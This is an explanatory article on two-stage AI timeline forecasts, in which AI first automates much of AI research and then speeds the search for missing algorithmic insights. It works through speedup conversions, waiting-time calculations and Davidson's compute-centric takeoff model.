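# Two-stage AI timeline forecasts: automating AI research first, then finding the missing insights

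## What is a two-stage timeline forecast?

An AI timeline forecast is an estimate of when artificial intelligence will reach a stated level of ability. Forecasters usually spread their probability over many years and quote the median, the date by which they think there is a 50% chance that AI will have reached that level. A two-stage timeline forecast divides the time until then into two stages. In the first, AI built with roughly today's methods improves until it substantially speeds up AI research. In the second, the faster research produces whatever algorithms are still missing, and advanced AI follows. The end point is usually artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can perform nearly all cognitive tasks as well as a human professional.

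A forecaster has to name the milestone precisely, because the answers depend heavily on the wording. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that includes Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, reports in *AI Futures Model* (2025) that a 2023 survey of AI academics gave a median of 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task, and 2116 for every occupation becoming automatable. The forecasts in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) also explicitly assume that development goes as fast as is technically feasible and that no government steps in to slow it. A deliberate pause would push every date later without showing that the forecast was wrong.

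### The current paradigm, and whether scaling it is enough

Two-stage forecasts exist because people disagree about how far "the current paradigm" will go. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) defines the paradigm as three steps. A developer trains a large transformer (the neural-network design behind today's chatbots) to predict a very large body of human-made data, trains it further, for instance to follow instructions or to earn rewards for completing tasks, and then freezes its parameters so that the model no longer changes once people are using it. Scaling the paradigm means doing all this with more computing power and more data.

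The same paper distinguishes evolutions of the paradigm from paradigm shifts. Evolutions are topics that many researchers are already working on with frontier-scale models, and the paper forecasts that AGI will need some of them. A paradigm shift would be something like a completely new architecture or training procedure, which the paper describes as nearly impossible to predict.

A missing insight is an algorithmic idea that advanced AI needs and that scaling today's methods would not supply. It isn't always clear what counts as one. Continual learning, the ability to keep learning from experience after training ends, might need only a patch to present systems or might need a new design, so people who agree that it is missing can still disagree about whether it takes a new paradigm.

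*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, calls the question of whether scaling is enough "arguably the central disagreement". Both sides expect benchmark scores to keep rising, so higher scores alone will not settle it. They disagree about whether the gains will carry over to tasks that are really new. People who think scaling is enough allow for incremental improvements in architecture. *Foom & Doom 1* argues, against this view, that a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" remains undiscovered, and cites the human brain as proof that such a thing can exist. It concludes that most researchers who work on large language models (LLMs) underestimate what real AGI could do.

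Kokotajlo's view falls between these positions. He has been "very unimpressed" by talk of the paradigm's limits, since so many supposed limits have been overcome in the last ten years. But he finds it plausible that continual learning and data efficiency (how much a system learns from each example) are real limits. He would not be that surprised if progress on both so far covered only a small fraction of the distance to human level.

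### One stage or two

The new-paradigm branch of a forecast covers the case where the sceptics are right and AGI requires at least one insight that today's methods lack. There are two ways to reason about this case.

In a one-stage forecast, human researchers look for the missing insight at human speed. *Will scaling work*, an older essay written as a debate between a Believer and a Skeptic, has this structure. It forecasts that if scaling keeps working, powerful AI will arrive by 2040 or much sooner and speed up further AI progress. If scaling fails, the path to AGI looks "much longer and more intractable". In this forecast, AI helps with research only if scaling works.

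One-stage reasoning does not have to be pessimistic. Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* predicts that if scaling stalled, the labs would spend a few confused months trying proposals they already have, and scaling would then resume. This forecast does not depend on help from AI.

A two-stage forecaster instead drops the assumption that the search for the missing insight will run at human pace. Scaling can fall short of AGI and still automate a large part of AI research, which would speed up that search. In December 2025, Kokotajlo doubted that continual learning or human-level data efficiency was necessary for AI research to accelerate dramatically, and he expected paradigm shifts of that sort to start happening soon after the acceleration.

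As premises, the argument runs like this:

1. Advanced AI needs at least one missing insight.
2. AI built with today's methods, and without that insight, can take over much of the work of AI research.
3. Research with that much AI help goes much faster than it would with human researchers alone.
4. The search for the missing insight speeds up along with the rest of the research.

It follows that the insight arrives sooner than it would have at human pace.

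Events will eventually show whether each of the four premises is true, but the present evidence is very uneven. Researchers can already test the claims about automation and speed by measuring which tasks AI completes and by comparing engineers who have AI help with engineers who do not. Evidence that advanced AI needs a missing insight is indirect at best, and a forecaster who assumes it is mostly asking what would happen if the sceptics were right. The claim that the speedup extends to the search for that insight rests on argument, because nobody can run a trial on the search for an idea that nobody has had yet.

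The forecast's two stages are also in some tension. If today's AI lacks something that general intelligence requires, it may also lack something that research requires. Kokotajlo answers that scale could compensate. An AI might make up for poor data efficiency by learning from all of its deployed copies, and for the lack of continual learning by using very large file systems, regular updates to its weights and quick retraining on new tasks. He offers this only as a conjecture about engineering, and it is a reasonable one.

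Even if every premise is true, it follows only that the missing insights will come sooner, not that they will come soon. To conclude that they will come soon, a forecaster must also guess how many human-pace years of research remain, meaning the years it would take without help from AI. Dividing the human-pace years left after stage one by the speedup gives a first approximation to the length of stage two. An insight a century away at human pace could still be far off after a large speedup.

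### What goes into AI progress

AI progress has four main inputs: research staff, experiment compute, algorithms and training compute. Research staff design experiments and write the code for them, and experiment compute is the computing power a laboratory has to run them. Together, these two inputs improve algorithms, which are the methods for building and training models. Training compute is the computing power used to train the model itself, and better algorithms let a given amount of it produce a more capable model.

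AI that does research adds labor to this process but no chips, so disputes over the size of the speedup are often about compute for experiments. They are also about research taste, the skill of choosing research directions and experiments and learning from their results, because a laboratory with limited compute makes more progress when it chooses its experiments well.

Data is another input, but it is mostly implicit in the main models. Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, lists the absence of data among his model's limitations. The AI Futures Project in effect assumes that data improves in proportion to algorithms, and Lifland guesses that modelling data properly would lengthen his timelines a bit.

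Forecasters multiply training compute by the efficiency of the algorithms to get a single quantity called effective compute. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* explains efficiency as how much more training compute the old algorithms would have needed to match the new ones. If a new technique halves the compute needed to reach a given capability, a laboratory that adopts it and also triples its training compute raises its effective compute sixfold. Davidson gives the example that one FLOP (a single arithmetic operation) with 2025 software might be worth ten with 2020 software.

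Plotting capability against effective compute rather than the date helps because the inputs will not keep growing at today's rate. Lifland explained in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, a podcast interview, that he expects growth in chips and research staff to slow within a few years if AI has not automated a good deal by then, while automation would speed progress up. A trend line plotted against the date misses both effects.

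Effective compute is undefined until someone chooses a measure of capability, because efficiency means reaching the same capability with less compute. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* acknowledges this problem and adds that the idea of training compute as a single number that determines capability "seems increasingly fraught".

### Several kinds of speedup

A "research speedup multiplier" is how many times faster research goes with AI than without it. The term covers several quantities that are easily confused. Labour uplift is the factor by which staff would have to grow in number or speed to match AI's help, and coding uplift is the same factor for programming alone. The software progress speedup is how many times faster algorithms improve because of AI. The overall progress speedup is how many times faster AI capabilities improve, counting both software and compute.

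Labour uplift, software progress speedup and overall progress speedup can differ a lot for the same AI system. Lifland and Jurkovic (2025), in *Timelines Forecast*, supposed that a certain level of AI might make researchers 50% more productive, a labour uplift of 1.5. They guessed that this might make algorithmic progress only 15% faster, a software progress speedup of 1.15, because compute would hold the work back. Jurkovic also assumed that algorithms supplied half of all AI progress in 2024, which would make overall progress only 7 or 8% faster. A reported "speedup" is therefore hard to interpret unless we know which of the three it measures.

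### Time horizons and milestones

The best-known measure of how much research work AI can do is the time horizon, from METR, an organisation that tests the abilities of AI systems. It is the length of task an AI can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person, not the AI. In April 2025, Lifland and Jurkovic put the 80% time horizon of Anthropic's model Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 15 minutes, meaning it succeeded four times in five on tasks that take a skilled person about that long. By the time of Lifland's interview, the latest figure was about 14 hours, at the more lenient 50% success rate.

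Forecasters can extend the trend in time horizons, but they also need to know which time horizon would amount to full automation of coding. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead now say it is unclear which one would, or whether any finite one would.

The first stage of the forecast ends at a milestone in the automation of AI research. Forecasters expect the first such milestone to be the Automated Coder (AC). An AI company has reached AC when it would rather lose its human programmers than its coding AI. The AI Futures Project defines AC more formally as an AI that, if placed in a present-day lab and run on 5% of the lab's compute, would be as productive as all the lab's human coders working without AI.

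The Superhuman Coder (SC) is an older and stricter milestone, from the April 2025 forecasts. The company reaches it when it could use 5% of its compute to run 30 times as many AI agents as it has human research engineers, and each agent would on average finish coding tasks 30 times as fast as the best of those engineers. These tasks include carrying out experiments but not deciding which ones to run.

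The Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) does both, and makes human researchers unnecessary for AI software research. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) places it roughly at the point where a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. The group's earlier work required a SAR to be 30 times as fast and 30 times as numerous as the best researchers, but the current definition only requires it to match them.

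No milestone marks the exact end of stage one. AC is a natural candidate, but research could speed up a lot before any company reaches it, and could stay short of compute for some time after that.

### The models, and what they leave out

Davidson's June 2023 model simulates the time between AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that could automate all of them. In April 2025, Lifland and Jurkovic, with forecasters from the firm FutureSearch, published a forecast of when a superhuman coder (SC) would arrive. It supplemented *AI 2027*, a scenario by Kokotajlo, Lifland and others in which superhuman AI arrives in 2027. The AI Futures Model of December 2025 replaced that forecast with a single model that runs from the automation of coding to superintelligence.

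Three revisions followed in 2026. In April, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for AC from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead added coding uplift and company revenue as ways to estimate when AC will arrive. In November, Lifland and colleagues concluded that SAR would probably arrive during 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development much.

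Davidson's model and the AI Futures Model both measure progress in effective compute, while one of the two methods in the April 2025 forecast measures it in months of progress at the 2024 rate. None of them has a separate branch for new paradigms. The closest thing is the 2025 forecast's allowance for unforeseen gaps, with medians of 5.5 months for Lifland and 3 months for Jurkovic. That allowance covers progress to a superhuman coder (SC), not to AGI. Kokotajlo raised the possibility of treating new paradigms as a percentage chance per year of changing the slope of the time-horizon trend, but as an open question about how to extrapolate.

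Davidson is the most explicit about the omission. In his framework, developers reach AGI by improving and scaling the current paradigm, "not by discovering new algorithmic paradigms", and some amount of compute, however vast, would have been enough to train AGI with the algorithms of 2020. Better algorithms only reduce how much is needed. The framework therefore leaves out any insight that AGI would require regardless of compute. A forecaster who believes such an insight is needed can use the models' estimates of how fast research will go, but has to argue separately for what the research will find.

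## How much does a research speedup shorten the wait for a missing insight?

Dividing the remaining human-pace years by the speedup gives a sensible answer only if the speedup is in overall progress, not just employee productivity. In November 2026, Lifland and colleagues estimated that AI was making overall progress at Anthropic 1.7 times as fast as it had been historically. They pointed out that this is a much larger effect than making the employees 1.7 times as productive.

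### Converting one speedup into another

A worked example needs two assumptions. The first is that software progress is proportional to labour to the power 0.4 when experiment compute stays the same. The second is that better software supplies half of all AI progress and growth in training compute supplies the other half. The 0.4 is invented. The second assumption is more common, and Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* also makes it, counting every source of progress other than additional compute as software.

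Suppose a laboratory's AI makes its staff 70% more productive, a labour uplift of 1.7. Raising 1.7 to the power 0.4 gives a software progress speedup of about 1.24. Training compute grows no faster than before, so its speedup is 1. The overall progress speedup is the average of the two, about 1.12, because the growth rates of training compute and algorithmic efficiency add up to the growth rate of effective compute.

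For an overall speedup of 1.7, software has to improve 2.4 times as fast, since the average of 2.4 and 1 is 1.7. Getting 2.4 from labour alone takes an uplift of 2.4 to the power 2.5, or about 9. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) assumes that people work only on the tasks AI can't do, so if AI takes over half of the tasks, twice as much human labour goes into each of the rest. In that model, a ninefold uplift would mean that AI had taken over about 89% of the tasks.

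The overall speedup depends a good deal on the constants. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, a response to Anthropic's claims about its model Claude Mythos Preview, sets the exponent on labour at 0.55 and software's share of progress at two-thirds. The exponent on experiment compute is then 0.45, because ten times the labour with ten times the compute should give ten times the research. With these values, a labour uplift of 4 makes software progress about 2.15 times as fast and overall progress about 1.75 times as fast. With the invented constants, overall progress is only 1.37 times as fast.

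Redwood Research also considers exponents of 0.3 and 0.7 somewhat plausible. With those, a labour uplift of 4 gives an overall speedup of 1.3 or 2.1.

Estimates of how labour uplift converts into overall progress can differ as much as estimates of the uplift itself. Redwood Research's constants imply that doubling the pace of overall progress takes a labour uplift of about 5.3, and Redwood Research reads the AI Futures Project's model as requiring about 8. Anthropic said a doubling would take roughly ten times the uplift it observed. If the observed uplift was the fourfold figure from its staff survey, the requirement would be about 40, which Redwood Research finds very hard to believe. All of these conversions describe the pace at one moment and leave out diminishing returns. They are also least reliable for very large uplifts, where a shortage of compute may hold research back much more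 than a fixed exponent implies.

Labour uplift also has more than one meaning. Redwood Research distinguishes serial uplift, as if every employee worked faster, from parallel uplift, as if the company had hired more people like its current staff. A parallel uplift helps much less than a serial one of the same size, and the conversion above is for serial uplift.

METR (2026) makes a different distinction, borrowed from the economics of price indices. The time AI saves can be measured on the tasks people did before they had it or on the tasks they do now. The first measure understates the uplift in the value of their work because it ignores the gain from switching to tasks that AI has made faster. The second overstates it because people would not have attempted many of their present tasks without AI. For example, a researcher who used to produce two charts for every draft and now produces twenty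 would have needed far longer to do the work by hand, but she isn't that many times more useful. The uplift in value lies between the two measures, and it is the figure to use in the conversion.

Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Coding is only part of a researcher's job, so this does not mean that they did eight times as much research. Kwa (2026), writing for METR, uses Anthropic's figure and finds that if the new code is as good and as concise as the old code, researcher uplift from coding agents is still above 2 under all the standard economic models. Kwa says that others at METR disagree with his assumptions and his conclusion. Even if he is right, an uplift of 2 gives an overall speedup of only 1.16 with the invented constants.

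These conversions can also reconcile measurements that look inconsistent. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*, METR found that Anthropic staff reported being about 12 times as productive with AI, while the company's benchmark scores rose only 1.9 times as fast as before. With the invented constants, a 12-fold labour uplift would make overall progress about 1.85 times as fast, so both figures could be right.

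### The waiting time

The software progress speedup is the one that matters for finding an insight. More training compute makes models larger, but a person or an AI still has to come up with the idea and test it.

Let W be the number of human-pace years until researchers would find the missing insight. Stage one ends after T years, and from then on research runs m times as fast. If W is less than T, people find the insight before the speedup begins, and it arrives after W years. Otherwise, T years of the work are already done, W − T human-pace years remain, and the insight arrives after

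T + (W − T)/m years.

An insight 15 human-pace years away, with T = 3 and m = 3, would arrive after 3 + 12/3 = 7 years.

Nobody has measured W, so its value here is an assumption. A convenient choice is an exponential distribution with a mean of 15 years, in which an insight not yet found has the same chance, about 6.5%, of turning up in each year of human-pace research. The median is 10.4 years, well below the mean because of a long tail of very late arrivals. Faster research never changes the order of the possible arrival dates, so putting the median W into the formula gives the median arrival date.

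| Stage one ends after | m = 1.5 | m = 3 | m = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 7.3 years | 4.1 years | 1.9 years |
| 3 years | 7.9 years | 5.5 years | 3.7 years |
| 6 years | 8.9 years | 7.5 years | 6.4 years |

If stage one takes three years (T = 3), a threefold speedup brings the median forward by almost five years compared with no speedup. Raising the speedup to tenfold brings it forward by less than two more, and an infinite speedup would gain only another nine months or so, because no speedup applies during the first three years. Each year of delay in stage one pushes the median back by two-thirds of a year at m = 3 and by nine-tenths at m = 10. A tenfold speedup that starts after six years gives a later median than a threefold speedup that starts after three.

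So once the multiplier is around 3, its start date soon matters more than its size, provided W is moderate. If the insight were a hundred years away at the human pace, a threefold speedup starting after three years would bring it in about 35 years and a tenfold speedup in about 13, and the size of the multiplier would matter far more than a year or two in T.

Confusing the kinds of speedup also distorts the estimated wait. Suppose again that T = 3, and that AI is reported to give "a 1.7x speedup". If that is a labour uplift, the invented constants make m about 1.24 and the median wait 9.0 years. If it is an overall speedup, m is 2.4 and the median is 6.1 years. Putting 1.7 straight into the formula as m gives 7.4 years, which is wrong in both cases.

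### Staff and chips that keep growing

Dividing W, the wait in human-pace years, by a research speedup of m gives the exact wait if the laboratory's staff and experiment compute would otherwise have stayed constant. In METR's model, algorithmic efficiency S improves at a rate of R × S^(1 − β), where R is research output and β measures how much harder each further gain becomes. Reaching a given level of efficiency therefore takes a fixed total of research output, however steeply the difficulty rises. Research that runs m times as fast produces the remaining output in 1/m of the time. If ideas get harder to find, W is longer, but the wait is still W/m.

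A speedup saves less time if research inputs are already growing. Suppose research output would have grown by 30% a year anyway (another invented figure). It would then have tripled in about 4.2 years without the speedup, so a lasting threefold speedup can bring an insight forward by at most about 4.2 years, however far off the insight is. In the example with T = 3 and m = 3, the median wait becomes 7.2 years, compared with 5.5 under the simple formula.

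The AI Futures Project found a related mistake in its own 2025 forecast of superhuman coders. The forecast implicitly assumed that a lasting twofold research uplift would double the growth rate of software efficiency forever. With diminishing returns, the growth rate jumps and then falls back.

A forecaster therefore has to say what a human-pace estimate includes. *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*, an essay on the assumptions behind the *AI 2027* scenario, now has a correction from Lifland that some of the estimates "aren't software-only" and include recent rates of compute scaling. If W is based on fast-growing compute and that growth slows, the insight will come later than the formula gives.

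### Multipliers that rise, and insights in sequence

The formula also treats the speedup as a single jump, but AI's help would more likely keep growing. If the multiplier m starts at 1.5 after three years and then doubles every two years, the median wait is 5.9 years, compared with 7.9 if m stayed at 1.5. That is close to the 5.5 years that a constant threefold speedup gives.

The nearest published precedent for this kind of calculation is the *Takeoff Forecast*, a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario. It estimates how long humans alone would need to get from each milestone to the next, then divides that time by a research speed multiplier that rises along the way. It allows 19 years at human pace to get from the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) to an AI vastly better than the best human researcher, with a multiplier of 25 at the start and 250 at the end. If the multiplier stayed at 25, this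 step would take about nine months. If it instead rises to 250 by the same percentage for each human-pace year of work done, the step takes between three and four months. The forecast's median dates for the two milestones, July and November 2027, are four months apart.

Reaching superintelligence then takes 95 more years of research at human pace, which is sped up by multipliers from 250 to 2,000. These multipliers fit a century of research into a few months, but they apply to AI that can already do all the research itself, which AI can't yet do in stage one of a two-stage forecast.

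The number of human-pace years is also very uncertain. The 80% interval for the 19-year step runs from 2.3 to 380 years, which becomes about a month to about 15 years when divided by 25. Knowing where the true value lies in that interval would matter more than any plausible refinement of the multiplier. The 15-year mean for W in the worked example is no better founded than the 19-year estimate.

The wait is also longer when one insight depends on another. If advanced AI needs two insights, each taking an average of 15 human-pace years to find, and researchers can start looking for the second only once they have the first, the median wait without AI help is about 25 years. With T = 3, it falls to 10.4 years at m = 3 and 5.2 at m = 10. The size of the multiplier matters more than it did for one insight because more research remains when the speedup begins. The first insight might also make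 AI a better researcher, which would raise the multiplier for the second search and make it shorter than these figures suggest.

### Mixing the two branches

We have assumed so far that an insight is certainly missing. Most forecasters are unsure of this, so they have to combine two cases, one where the current paradigm is enough and one where it isn't. If the current paradigm has a 0.6 probability of being enough, and advanced AI would then have a 0.8 probability of arriving within ten years, the first case contributes 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 to the total ten-year probability.

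The new-paradigm branch has the remaining probability of 0.4. Ten calendar years consist of T years of research at human pace, then 10 − T years at m times that pace. With T = 3 and m = 3, this gives 3 + 21 = 24 human-pace years of work, and under the exponential distribution there is an 80% chance that the insight has been found by then. Without the speedup, there would be only ten human-pace years of work and a 49% chance.

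| New-paradigm branch | Insight within ten years | Total for both branches |
|---|---|---|
| No speedup | 49% | 67% |
| T = 3, m = 3 | 80% | 80% |
| T = 6, m = 1.5 | 55% | 70% |

In these totals, advanced AI arrives as soon as the insight is found. Developers would still have to build and train a system that uses the insight, and if that took a year, the 80% would fall to 78%.

The last row assumes that a missing insight also makes AI worse at research, so stage one takes twice as long and the speedup is half as large. This speedup raises the total by less than 3 percentage points over the forecast with no speedup, compared with about 12 for the independent speedup in the row above. The correlation between the branches thus removes four-fifths of the gain.

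It matters this much because the forecast uses T and m only where an insight is missing. In the other branch, AI research may speed up a lot, but the 0.8 already includes that. A forecaster therefore needs the speed of research *given that today's methods lack something important*, and an estimate made without that condition can be badly wrong. Suppose someone believes that T = 1 and m = 4 if the current paradigm suffices, and that T = 6 and m = 1.5 if it does not. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, these average to T = 3 and m = 3. If that person reported the averages as a best guess and used them in the new-paradigm branch, they would get 80%, although their beliefs imply 70%.

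An early speedup would also be evidence about whether the current paradigm suffices. Suppose the chance of seeing a large speedup within three years is 0.9 if it does and 0.3 if it does not. Someone who started with a 40% probability that an insight is missing should lower it to about 18% after seeing such a speedup. The expected wait would then be shorter both because the search is faster and because a search is less likely to be needed.

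The published models give only indirect evidence of how strongly the branches are correlated. In the AI Futures Model, early automation tends to go with a fast stage two, because some parameters govern the effect of automation both before and after coding is fully automated. Successive doublings of AI's research uplift speed up at least as sharply as in the *AI 2027* forecast in 17% of all its simulations, and in 35% of those that reach a superhuman coder in 2027. But this is a correlation between timelines and takeoff within a single paradigm.

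Kokotajlo isn't sure that even this correlation is right. Part of him thinks takeoff should be extremely fast on longer timelines, because a lot of compute will have accumulated by then and the first methods to cross the threshold will use it inefficiently. In the worked example, that would mean a late stage one and a large multiplier. With T = 6 and m = 10, the ten-year total is 86%, higher than with T = 3 and m = 3, even though the median wait for the insight is a year longer. The four years left after stage one would contain 40 human-pace years of research, enough to reach most of the distribution's long tail.

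## How did the compute-centric takeoff model turn partial automation into faster progress?

Davidson's 2023 model calculates the research speedup multiplier from the share of research work that AI does, instead of having the forecaster choose it by hand. In each small time step, the best available AI takes over some tasks, the people who did them move to the tasks that remain, and research and economic output both rise. The extra research and money then make the next improvement in AI come sooner.

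The simulated period runs from 20% automation of cognitive tasks to full automation. Davidson weighted each task by what people earned from it in 2020. He counts a task as automatable only if organisations would profit from adapting their work to the AI and could do so within a year if they made it a priority. There must also be enough computing power in the world to run AI in place of everyone who does the task. He admits that the 20% starting point is fairly arbitrary, but reaching it would be a large economic event, since labour earns about half of a $100 trillion world economy and a fifth of that half is $10 trillion a year.

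### From training compute to automated tasks

The model needs an estimate of how much compute it would take, using 2020 algorithms, to train AI that can do every cognitive task. Davidson's best guess is 10^36 FLOP. He started from Ajeya Cotra's 2020 Bio Anchors report, which estimated the compute needed for transformative AI partly from comparisons with brains and other biological systems. He multiplied its median of 10^35 FLOP by ten because AGI is a harder target than transformative AI. The largest public training run in mid-2022 used about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, roughly 300 billion times less than Davidson's estimate.

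The model also uses a lower requirement, for AI that can do only 20% of the tasks. Davidson's best guess for it is 10^32 FLOP. The ratio between the two requirements is called the effective FLOP gap. His best guesses give a gap of 10,000, but he finds anything from 10 to 100 million plausible.

The evidence for the size of the gap is weak and conflicting. *Takeoff speeds report*, the full document behind Davidson's summary, includes an estimate based on human brains. A brain 10% larger goes with about 4.5 more IQ points, so one ten times larger might add about 110, enough to go from performing less than 20% of tasks to performing nearly all of them. Making an AI model ten times larger takes about 100 times the training compute, which suggests a gap of only 100-fold. Language models suggest a wider gap. GPT-3 took roughly 300 times the training compute of GPT-2, and Davidson guesses that two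 improvements of that size would be needed, which makes the gap about 100,000-fold.

These estimates differ largely because the brain comparison treats ability as a single scale, while AI's abilities are much more uneven. A calculator, for example, can multiply seven-digit numbers, which someone with an IQ of 45 cannot do in their head. If AI can be very good at some tasks and very bad at others, it could do a fifth of the world's cognitive work long before it could do the rest. But if companies find it hard to hand over only part of a job, AI may automate little until it can do nearly all of the job, which would narrow the gap.

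The model interpolates the compute needed for other levels of automation on a logarithmic scale, with spacing that depends on the gap. With the best-guess values, AI can do 10% of tasks at about 10^31 FLOP and half of them at about 5 × 10^33. These figures are effective compute, so both better algorithms and more chips count towards them.

### The equation for software progress

Effective compute in the largest training run is the efficiency of the software, times the FLOP that a dollar buys, times the dollars spent. For software, the equation is

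S = k × Q^r

where S is software efficiency, Q is all the research input so far, k is a constant and r measures the returns to research. In words, each doubling of cumulative research input doubles software efficiency r times. *Takeoff speeds report* puts r at about 1.25, so doubling Q makes software about 2.4 times as efficient. Each doubling of efficiency then takes about 1.7 times as much research as the one before. This is the same relation as in METR's model, with β = 1/r = 0.8.

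To calculate Q, the model raises each year's research input to a power λ and adds up the results. If λ is below 1, doubling the number of researchers in a year less than doubles that year's contribution, because they get in each other's way or duplicate work. A single rise in the yearly input gives only a temporary jump in growth, so lasting acceleration requires AI to keep taking over more of the research.

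The data behind r are thin. The report measures inputs by counting authors in three subfields of machine learning, a number that had grown by 20% to 42% a year after adjustments. Its best example for output is a benchmark on which the compute needed for a fixed score halved every 16 months. Davidson deliberately assumed slower progress for AGI, with efficiency doubling every 2.5 years.

### How automation feeds back into research

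If AI takes over half of all research tasks, people can put twice as much work into each remaining task, as in METR's model. The AI can also do far more of the automated tasks than people did, because a laboratory can run many copies of it. This extra output helps more when additional work on one task can make up for too little work on another. The parameter ρ measures how well it can, and a more negative value means that the unautomated tasks hold research back more.

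With Davidson's best guess of ρ = −0.5, automating a share x of the tasks gives a labour uplift between

1/(1 − x) and 1/(1 − x)^3.

The lower limit includes only the gain from people moving to other tasks. The upper limit assumes an unlimited supply of AI labour, and its exponent is 1 − 1/ρ, which is 3 here.

| Share of tasks automated | Lowest uplift | Highest uplift |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.25 | 1.95 |
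| 50% | 2 | 8 |
| 75% | 4 | 64 |

METR's simpler model uses the lower limit, so a ninefold uplift requires AI to do 89% of the tasks. At the upper limit, the same uplift requires only about 52%. The share of the work AI does is therefore only a rough guide to how much it helps.

Software progress speeds up by less than these uplifts because the model limits how far labour can make up for a shortage of experiment compute. The parameter λ reduces the speedup further.

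The same process operates in hardware research, where each doubling of cumulative input gives about 5.2 doublings of FLOP per dollar. Automation also raises economic output, and some of the extra money goes into larger training runs. Once AI can automate 6% of tasks, the model assumes that investors and governments "wake up" to its potential. The share of the world's chips used in the largest training run then roughly triples each year until it reaches a cap. The effects of investment and automation multiply, so if each doubles the input to hardware research, the total quadruples.

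In this model, AI research is also somewhat easier to automate than the economy as a whole. By the time AI can automate 20% of the economy, it may already do 40% of research tasks, and research will be going a good deal faster.

### What the model predicted

With best-guess inputs and no help from AI, crossing the gap takes about 12 years. Automation cuts this to about 5. Davidson then ran 10,000 simulations with inputs drawn from ranges. Among the simulations that reached full automation by 2100, the median time from 20% to 100% automation was 2.9 years. A tenth took less than 0.8 years, and a tenth took more than 12.5.

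He thought the model ignored both sudden jumps and ordinary delays, so his own range was wider than the model's. He kept a median of 3 years but put a 10% chance on more than 20 years and a 10% chance on less than about four months.

The speedup comes late in the simulations, as the median doubling times show.

| Years before full automation | Software efficiency doubles every | FLOP per dollar doubles every |
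|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.9 years | 3.1 years |
| 5 | 2.4 years | 2.7 years |
| 2 | 1.2 years | 1.2 years |
| 1 | 0.2 years | 0.3 years |

In the model, software improves only 1.2 times as fast five years before full automation as it does ten years before. That ratio rises to 2.4 two years before full automation and to more than ten one year before. Some of this speedup comes from rising human investment, so AI's own contribution is smaller. The model therefore supports a software progress speedup of 3 early in stage two only if full automation is just a couple of years away.

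The median date for full automation in the simulations was 2043, and the single best-guess scenario gave 2044. The model can also allow developers to train a smaller AI and compensate by having it think for longer, which moves the best-guess date about five years earlier. The AI Futures Project gives the model's forecast as 2040 with Davidson's settings.

Both compute and algorithms have since improved faster than Tom Davidson expected. The AI Futures Project reports that, with updated data, his model gives medians in the late 2020s or early 2030s. Davidson had estimated that a less cautious assumption about software would bring AGI forward by 2 to 5 years. Training requirements matter even more. When he lowered the median requirement from about 10^36 to 10^31 FLOP, the median AGI date moved to 2034 and the median time from 20% to 100% automation fell to 1.7 years.

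New inputs alone changed the model's forecast by about ten years. This is a reason to distrust any single date from the model, but less of a reason to distrust the feedback from automation to research, which the updated data did not test.

### Why Bio Anchors gave a later date

Cotra projected each component of effective compute at rates that did not depend on what AI could do, so in her projection an AI that could do half of all research would not make the next AI arrive any sooner. *Takeoff speeds report* calculates that, at her rates, crossing a 10,000-fold gap in effective compute would take between 11 and 15 years.

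Davidson used the same distribution of training requirements as Bio Anchors and got a median of 2043, compared with its median of 2053. He attributes about six years of the difference to AI that speeds up research and the economy before AGI arrives, and about two to faster growth in the share of world output spent on a training run. Other changes, such as allowing AI to think for longer, also affect the date, and some parts of his model push it later.

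The six years are the model's closest measure of how much time AI's help saves when no insight is missing. They include the effects of faster chip design and a richer economy as well as faster software research. The saving is modest compared with the enormous speedups at the end of the simulations because those speedups apply only to the last few years.

Astral Codex Ten noted that Cotra later moved her estimate earlier, to 2040, partly because of Davidson's work, which put her date ahead of his. The essay suggests that forecasters may unintentionally adjust their parameters until the answer matches what people around them already believe. The model's 16 main parameters and about 50 others would leave plenty of room for this. Astral Codex Ten also found that the model's conservative preset removes the explosive growth altogether.

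### Criticisms of the gap, the tasks and the bottlenecks

If the requirement for AGI stays the same, a wider gap makes takeoff longer but brings AGI sooner. With a wider gap, AI reaches the 20% level with less compute, so it starts helping with research earlier.

This holds only if the gap changes and everything else stays fixed. If the last tasks are hard to automate because research has severe bottlenecks, the same bottlenecks would make early AI less helpful. Changing ρ from −0.5 to −1.25 lowers the maximum uplift at 50% automation from 8 to about 3.5. Combined with a gap of ten million and no option to think for longer, this change can make takeoff slower and AGI later. So whether slow takeoff goes with early AGI in the real world depends on why takeoff is slow.

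Less defensibly, the interpolation lowers the compute requirement for the easiest tasks when a forecaster raises it for the hardest. Suppose a forecaster raises the requirement for AGI from 10^36 to 10^39 FLOP but still thinks that the 20% level needs 10^32. The model widens the gap between the two to a factor of ten million and also spreads out the levels below 20%. AI can then do 5% of tasks with about a twelfth of the compute it needed before, and the "wake up" in investment comes about two and a half years sooner.

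Even if tasks that are spread widely above the 20% level are, on average, spread widely below it too, someone who thinks AGI is harder because it needs a missing insight has no reason to think that the insight makes simple office work easier to automate. Setting the lower levels in the code as fixed fractions of the 20% requirement removes the effect and, in the example, lengthens takeoff from about 8.6 years to 11.

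Another problem is that a list of tasks weighted by 2020 wages goes out of date as AI changes the work people do. Davidson acknowledges that people also create new tasks over time. A forecaster can partly allow for this by making ρ more negative, so that automated tasks lose importance, and by raising the requirement for AGI to include the new tasks. The requirement then depends on what people will be doing when AGI arrives, which the forecaster has to predict before running the model.

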